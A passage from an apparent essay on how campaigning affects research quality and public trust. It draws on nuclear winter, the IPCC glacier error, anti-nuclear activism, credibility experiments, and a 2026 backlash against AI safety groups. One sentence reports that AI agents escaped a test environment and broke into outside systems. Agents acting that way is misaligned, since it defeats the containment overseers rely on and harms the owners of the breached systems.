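Even so, the research on nuclear winter was more reliable than the publicity. Within three years, other scientists had tested the claim and published a milder result, although the original, more frightening one was more useful to opponents of nuclear weapons. The 1983 team lowered its own estimates in 1990. People who took "less severe" to mean "false" then exaggerated the correction too.

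The science is still unsettled. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that a full-scale war could cause severe cooling for about a decade if enough smoke reached the upper atmosphere. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little smoke would rise that high to have much effect. The headline of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as "divided".

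Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report traces the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and finds that the uncertainty grows at every step. Much of the uncertainty is about what would burn in a modern city and how people would react. Many older studies assumed that countries would fire tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than exist today. The committee proposed that researchers instead examine wars with 2,000, 400 or 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. It did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate how much any of these wars would cool the world.

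The committee's main recommendation was that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. Navaie wants similar checking in AI safety. But the committee also gave a leading role to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons and helped to present the report. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wants less attention to extreme cases. That may be good science, but it is also convenient for the agency.

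Forty years on, nobody can fairly call nuclear winter a hoax or an established fact. Sagan's mistake was to sound sure too early.

### How a false date got into a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, reviews climate research for governments. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, a rule the International AI Safety Report also follows. Authors can estimate how much a cut in emissions would slow warming, but they can't tell governments to make the cut. Government delegates approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for their countries to reject the findings later.

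In 2007 an IPCC report on the effects of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. But many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that quickly.

The IPCC had taken the claim from a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental organisation that campaigns on climate change. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which relied on remarks by an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain, rather than a published study. A typing mistake may also have contributed to the date. A Russian glaciologist had estimated in 1996 how far glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by 2350, and the IPCC passage gave the same figures for the area of ice but dated them 2035.

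The IPCC's rules let authors use reports that hadn't been peer reviewed, as long as they checked the quality. Nobody checked the source of the claim about Himalayan glaciers. A reviewer for the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but it stayed in. Glacier experts were working on a separate volume about the physical science of climate change, which didn't contain the mistake. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers in 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, after glaciologists had traced its source.

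The British newspaper the *Mail on Sunday* reported that Murari Lal, who had helped to lead the chapter, had known the claim was poorly supported and kept it to put pressure on politicians. Lal denied saying this. If the report was accurate, a campaign's needs clearly changed what researchers published. If Lal was right, the authors were careless, perhaps because the claim fitted what they already believed. Readers couldn't have told from the chapter which of these had happened.

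The rule against prescribing policy gave no protection in either case. WWF's claim was a statement of fact, so a neutral report could include it without breaking the rule. Someone needed to check the sources in the footnotes, which is dull work that few people do when they find the conclusion plausible.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, to investigate how the IPCC worked. In August 2010 the council concluded that the IPCC's process had served society well but needed reform. It recommended that the IPCC handle unreviewed sources more strictly, have editors make sure authors answered reviewers' comments, and adopt a policy on conflicts of interest. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence behind them. IPCC leaders had appeared to promote particular policies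 in public, and the council warned that this could only hurt the panel's credibility. The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations over the next two years.

The Dutch environmental assessment agency separately checked the regional findings of the IPCC's 2007 report. It found several mistakes, including one of its own. The report said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lay below sea level, but this figure, which came from the agency, was the share of the country at risk of flooding. None of the mistakes undermined the main conclusions, but the agency noticed that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects without explaining this choice well. This was a mild form of selective reporting, even though nearly all of the report's individual statements were true.

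### The scientist's double duty

Schneider, who had helped correct the nuclear winter estimates, became one of the most prominent scientists warning about global warming. In a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*, he described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists have to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent a disaster. Preventing one, he said, requires winning public attention, which calls for frightening scenarios, simple statements and little mention of doubt. Schneider thought each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

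Critics often quoted the passage without its last sentence, as proof that climate scientists approved of exaggeration. This was unfair to Schneider, but even in the full passage he suggested that a scientist might have to balance honesty against influence. He later gave better advice, which was to use comparisons that conveyed both the danger and the uncertainty, and to back up short interviews with detailed articles and books. Elmore did something similar at the Meta protest, although she was less worried than Schneider about giving people a one-sided picture.

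In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as rising seas and melting Arctic ice. We would expect the opposite if activism had pushed climate science towards alarm. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level left out any future speeding-up in the flow of the ice sheets, because researchers couldn't yet model it well. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but many readers saw only the lower number.

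Brysse and colleagues attributed the pattern to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they hold dramatic results to a stricter standard than dull ones. Fear of being accused of alarmism may make this worse. Jimenez saw something similar in Washington, where people who were very worried about AI spoke as if they weren't.

The evidence is suggestive, but Brysse and colleagues didn't draw a random sample of predictions, and some well-known ones overstated warming or its effects. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued to grow as usual. Actual warming was slower, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the report had assumed. The glacier date was an overstatement too. Still, it's hard to conclude from this record that a generation of public campaigning made climate scientists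 systematically exaggerate. Scientists in the same field can also exaggerate in press interviews while making forecasts that are too cautious.

### Environmentalists and nuclear power

Writers on AI safety, including Habryka, often cite environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as a warning. The critic who argued with Miller blamed poor reasoning for the movement's opposition to both nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and doubted that environmentalism had done any good overall.

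There is good evidence that opposing nuclear power did serious harm. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution, even counting nuclear accidents. Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Germany, where the anti-nuclear movement was strongest, decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident to close all its reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal-fired power stations ran more.

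It is less clear how much of nuclear power's wider decline environmentalists caused. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the cancellations began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned more of the public against nuclear power. Electricity demand had slowed, interest rates had risen and reactors were costing far more than planned. Campaigners raised those costs by pressing for stricter rules and bringing lawsuits, but poor management and changing designs raised them too.

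The opposition may also have had causes other than poor reasoning. Many early campaigners were worried about nuclear weapons and radioactive waste, at a time when few people outside science were thinking about global warming. Someone can know the death rates and still object to a technology that might help more countries build bombs. A better criticism is that much of the movement kept its position for decades after climate change had altered the trade-off. One reason may be that people who decide reactors are worth the risk have little place in an anti-nuclear group.

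Miller thinks the demand for a pause is harder to distort than a vague aim such as environmental justice, because the name states the policy. But "Nuclear power? No thanks" was also a very clear slogan, and although clarity protects a campaign from being misunderstood, it may also make the campaign harder to revise.

Doubting whether environmentalism did any good overall goes too far. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. The agency was assessing its own rules, and campaigners deserve only part of the credit. Even so, any overall judgment of environmentalism should count benefits on this scale as well as the nuclear reactors that were never built.

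Environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power is good evidence that a campaign can hold on to a bad position, but poor evidence that a research community will adopt that position too. Climate scientists shared the movement's main concern, and some had joined its protests, but they didn't have to oppose nuclear power as a result. In November 2013 Hansen, Emanuel and two other climate scientists published an open letter asking environmentalists to support it, and the IPCC has long included it among the ways to reduce emissions.

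### What the cases share

In each field, the people who should have checked the worst claims did not. Two researchers settled a question about saquinavir's dose in a hallway, Sagan published on nuclear winter in *Parade* before *Science*, and nobody traced the glacier date back to the campaign report it came from. Scientists' own eagerness for a new drug or a striking result caused some of the damage, whether or not there was a campaign.

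The people who corrected these claims were mostly insiders who shared the cause. TAG wanted AIDS drugs, Schneider was worried about nuclear war, and the glaciologists who exposed the 2035 date as an error accepted the evidence for global warming. They could correct the claims partly because they had independent positions or money and didn't need the campaign's approval to publish. Schneider worked at a national research centre, whereas many AI safety researchers depend on the same few donors as the campaigners. TAG's members had less protection and faced a year of hostility from other activists over their letter.

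None of these communities went insane, the way Habryka feared AI safety would. But they don't show that research usually survives activism, since people still discuss these cases partly because the research continued and left good records. If a field took up a cause and its careful members quietly left, there might be no one to write its history.

Choosing different cases would also give a different answer. The Eugenics Record Office, founded in New York State in 1910, combined research with advocacy under one leader, and its standards of evidence failed almost completely. It collected family histories to study heredity and campaigned for laws to sterilise people it considered unfit. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model sterilisation law and advised Congress on restricting immigration. In 1935, after American states had sterilised thousands of people, a scientific committee reviewed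 the office's huge collection of records and found it unsuitable for the study of human genetics.

No one knows how the better-known fields would have developed without campaigns, either. AIDS research might have been slower, or might have produced clearer answers about AZT. While activists were pressing governments, public funding for these fields grew and research tools improved, so it's impossible to isolate the effect of the activism. To estimate how often campaigning spoils research, a historian would have to list fields that took up a cause and similar ones that didn't, before looking at how any of them turned out.

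## What campaigning costs researchers in public trust

Nuclear winter got its bad reputation while other scientists were correcting the first estimates. Public trust does not necessarily follow the quality of research, so the two need separate evidence. Trust matters to AI safety researchers because a correct warning achieves little if nobody believes it. Many climate scientists avoid politics for fear of losing the public's trust, and several teams have run experiments to test whether political involvement has that effect.

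### Scientists who take a position

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. As Jacobs describes in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional man described as either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest post reported a recent measurement of carbon dioxide. Others added the risks of climate change, weighed two policies, or urged action without naming a policy. In the last two, Wilson supported a specific policy, either limiting emissions from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

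Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Kotcher and colleagues suspected that people objected to nuclear power itself rather than to a scientist advocating a policy. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in a 2014 poll, and some participants may have thought Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to build them.

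Only about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could have missed small losses. It also tested mild advocacy. One of Kotcher's colleagues wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants rated all the posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did, whether or not he took a position. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

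*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), by some of the same researchers, varied the topic as well as the policy. In the study, 2,453 Americans read an extract from a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He only described the danger in some versions, while in others he also proposed a mild law, such as requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants, or a divisive one, such as compulsory annual flu jabs. The table shows the change in his credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the version with no proposal.

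| Topic | Mild proposal | Divisive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (could be chance) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.17 (could be chance) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

The proposal for compulsory flu jabs lowered Wilson's credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while three of the other proposals raised it. People's beliefs about his motives explained part of the pattern, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public.

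*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) describes an experiment from October 2024 in which 2,856 Americans read a news report about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist joined it, supported it without taking part, or didn't appear in the report. The scientist's role made no difference to people's trust in environmental scientists, and the data were about 38 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The evidence about trust in the individual scientist was much weaker, but it showed no sign of a loss. The scientist's involvement also didn't increase support for the protesters' demands.

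Advocacy can also change what people trust a scientist for. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch people an article about replacing garden paving with plants. Readers found the professor who wrote it more credible when he urged them to make the change than when he only gave the facts, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But the paper also describes an earlier study in the United States and Germany, in which people thought a scientist who advocated was less objective but no less honest. A reputation for being one-sided is a bigger problem for a researcher whose main job is to judge evidence than for a campaigner.

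These studies measure public trust. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats credibility with other scientists as a separate concern, because only other scientists can properly judge whether a researcher's work is objective. A researcher could therefore keep the public's trust while colleagues begin to doubt the research.

### When a journal supports a candidate

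In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A random half learned about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

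Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. These are large effects, and the news also made Trump supporters less likely to request information from *Nature*. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement, 37 per cent asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had. Hearing about the endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

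The endorsement increased Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Zhang's results don't contradict Kotcher's, because supporting a candidate is different from supporting a policy. A scientist who wants lower emissions might belong to either party, but a journal that endorses Biden has openly taken a side against Trump's supporters. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a similar penalty for individuals when they had roughly 4,000 Americans rate made-up profiles of academics with different political leanings. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible, and academics who expressed stronger views lost more credibility.

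The audience's earlier opinion matters too. In the protest experiment, Republicans trusted environmental scientists much less than Democrats did, regardless of what the scientist in the report had done. Many may have already assumed that environmental scientists were on the other side, so they learned nothing new from a protest. Among people who hadn't heard about the endorsement, Trump supporters considered *Nature* less well informed than Biden supporters did, but the gap was about twice as large for American scientists in general, so the journal probably had more trust to lose. Zhang also found that the endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that surprise makes the loss worse, though the people who expected an endorsement may have trusted the journal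 less to begin with.

AI safety researchers are probably in a situation closer to *Nature*'s than to that of climate scientists. American voters have had decades to associate climate scientists with a party, but many are only now forming an opinion about people who warn about AI. Calling for safety tests resembles the mild proposals in the experiments, and calling for a pause in development may resemble calling for compulsory flu jabs. Election spending is the form of AI advocacy closest to an endorsement, and it grew a lot in 2026. Supporting candidates from both parties might reduce the damage, but none of these experiments tested that.

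### What people want from scientists

The largest recent survey suggests that most people don't object to scientists being involved in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it wasn't low in any country. 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter gave neutral answers to questions like these, so roughly half were in favour.

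But the people who most wanted scientists to take part already trusted them, while right-leaning people and conservatives were less keen. A campaign could therefore please most of the public but lose the minority whose trust was already weakest, and in a closely divided legislature that minority may decide whether a law passes. The survey also asked about scientists and policies in general, and someone who likes advocacy by scientists in general can still be annoyed when one of them proposes compulsory flu jabs.

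Liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did in the United States, but Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between politics and trust in most countries. In some others, including several in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, right-leaning people trusted scientists more than left-leaning people did. The American experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how a campaign would affect trust elsewhere.

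Staying out of politics doesn't guarantee trust either. Most climate scientists had never campaigned for anything, but many people still suspected their motives. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 survey in which only 32 per cent of Americans thought that the best available science influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time, and only 23 per cent thought that concern for the public's interests did.

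### The backlash of September 2026

AI safety researchers faced this kind of suspicion in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and the news media spent weeks covering the risks of AI. Trump administration officials then began attacking effective altruism, whose donors fund much of the field. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

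According to Nolan and Forlini, the administration wanted to prevent regulation because it feared a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market. They describe the attacks as a way to discredit wider public worry about AI. Effective altruism was an easy target because about 70 per cent of members surveyed in 2024 leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. Few of the officials' complaints were about the quality of research.

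The attacks don't seem to have made people less afraid of AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and write that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began. But people can fear AI and still distrust the researchers who warn about it, so the poll doesn't show that the researchers kept their credibility.

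### What the critics alleged

Other critics went into more detail about money and personal connections. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting public fear gives the testers more power. The foundation, which campaigns against what it considers online censorship, described METR as Anthropic's favourite evaluator and objected to the politics of METR's chief executive.

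The executive's politics have no bearing on whether METR's measurements are right, although Alabrese's results suggest that those politics could affect whether conservatives believe the measurements. The point about power is more serious, because people who define a danger do gain influence if governments then appoint them to judge it. METR needs AI companies' permission to test their unreleased models, so it isn't fully independent of them, even though it takes none of their money. Donors also pay for some of the journalism, as Coefficient Giving does at Transformer.

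The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, alleged something closer to a conspiracy. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claimed there was a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. The article concentrates on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing AI development that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their past jobs, conference talks and political donations, and linked Encode to it through its funders.

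Some of these ties are well documented. Anthropic supports Public First, as Transformer's reporters had already described. Nolan and Forlini confirm that many effective altruists work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of the closest personal ties is between Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Page Hedley, now one of Guidelight's leaders. Alexander (2026), defending the field in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes the *New Yorker*'s report that Amodei hired Hedley in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

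Other links are much weaker than Wang makes them sound. Wang notes that Hedley worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. But FTX collapsed in 2022, so the money came well before Hedley arrived. Wang also writes that two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July had accepted donations from Anthropic. But American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, and the lists Wang relies on combine donations from a company's employees with those from its political committee.

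Even the real ties don't prove that anyone planned the campaign. A week before the letter came out, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. People who had worried about this for years and already knew one another would probably have reacted at the same time without a plan. To show there was a plan, Wang would need something like messages or a schedule from before the event.

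Some of the criticism came from people who do not want less regulation. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Officials accused effective altruists of trying to hold the industry back, whereas Williams thought the movement was in no position to do so. Both criticisms draw on the movement's presence inside the companies.

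### How defenders answered

Alexander replied to the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products or get rules that keep out competitors. He pointed out that many people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Amodei also discussed the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

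The survey is a good answer to the charge that the companies invented the danger, but not to the complaint that the same donors pay for research and campaigns. A suspicious reader might also distrust it because Grace belongs to the AI safety community, though anyone could repeat the survey.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, argued that the industry was behind much of the backlash. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sort them into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR and the claim that effective altruism was a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Some of the most active accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and to Leading the Future, an industry-funded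 group that campaigns against AI regulation.

Gage's figures show that the industry spends heavily on elections. But Johnston went looking for accounts that were attacking AI safety, so the collection can't show how much of the overall criticism came from them. Johnston also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left. As in Wang's article, the timing is a weak sign of coordination, because people on both sides had an obvious reason to post after a famous resignation. Johnston and Wang both document shared interests and connections, but neither shows that anyone gave instructions.

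### Distance or disclosure

Formal separation did little to protect safety groups from determined critics. Wang acknowledges that Guidelight and Encode are separate from the AI companies but gives more weight to their funders and friendships. Johnston treats the industry's investors, campaign groups and allies in much the same way. A separate board or a different tax status would hardly have changed either article.

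Most people don't investigate an organisation this closely, so keeping research and campaigning apart may work better with them. The researchers who publish in *Nature* had no part in its endorsement, but Trump supporters still asked for fewer of the journal's articles about vaccines because they carried the same name. Trust in American scientists, who had a looser connection to the endorsement, fell only about 15 to 25 per cent as much as trust in *Nature*. A campaign under a different name would therefore probably do less harm to a research group, at least until the public learned of the connection.

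A research group with an advocacy arm could disclose it, but may lose some trust by doing so. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who openly acknowledged their values tended to seem less credible, depending partly on whether readers shared those values. However, Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which a persuasive message increased trust when people believed that climate scientists meant to persuade, and reduced it when they believed that scientists meant only to inform. So a group could lose more trust by campaigning when people think it is neutral than by admitting that it campaigns.

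Disclosure wouldn't have prevented the backlash. Habryka had warned in 2023 that concealed affiliations could make people suspect everyone, but Wang built most of a case from ties already visible on professional profiles, funders' websites and public donation records. Readers could also use those sources to find that the Longview money came before Hedley worked there. Nobody can check the anonymous donations that Public First Action has passed to super PACs in this way, so the field has no good reply to critics who assume the worst about that money.

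Being open about their views can also make researchers more convincing when they report unwelcome results, because people tend to trust someone who seems to be acting against their own interests. Many of METR's staff worry about how fast AI is advancing, and readers who know this have more reason to believe METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

On this evidence, distance mainly helps with casual readers, and disclosure mainly helps with people who are willing to check. Neither is likely to satisfy a committed opponent. None of the experiments tested a research group with a sister campaign, but someone could do so fairly cheaply. All participants would read the same finding about AI, but some would learn about the sister campaign from the research group and others from a hostile article. The difference in their trust would show how much a research group gains by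 disclosing the connection first.
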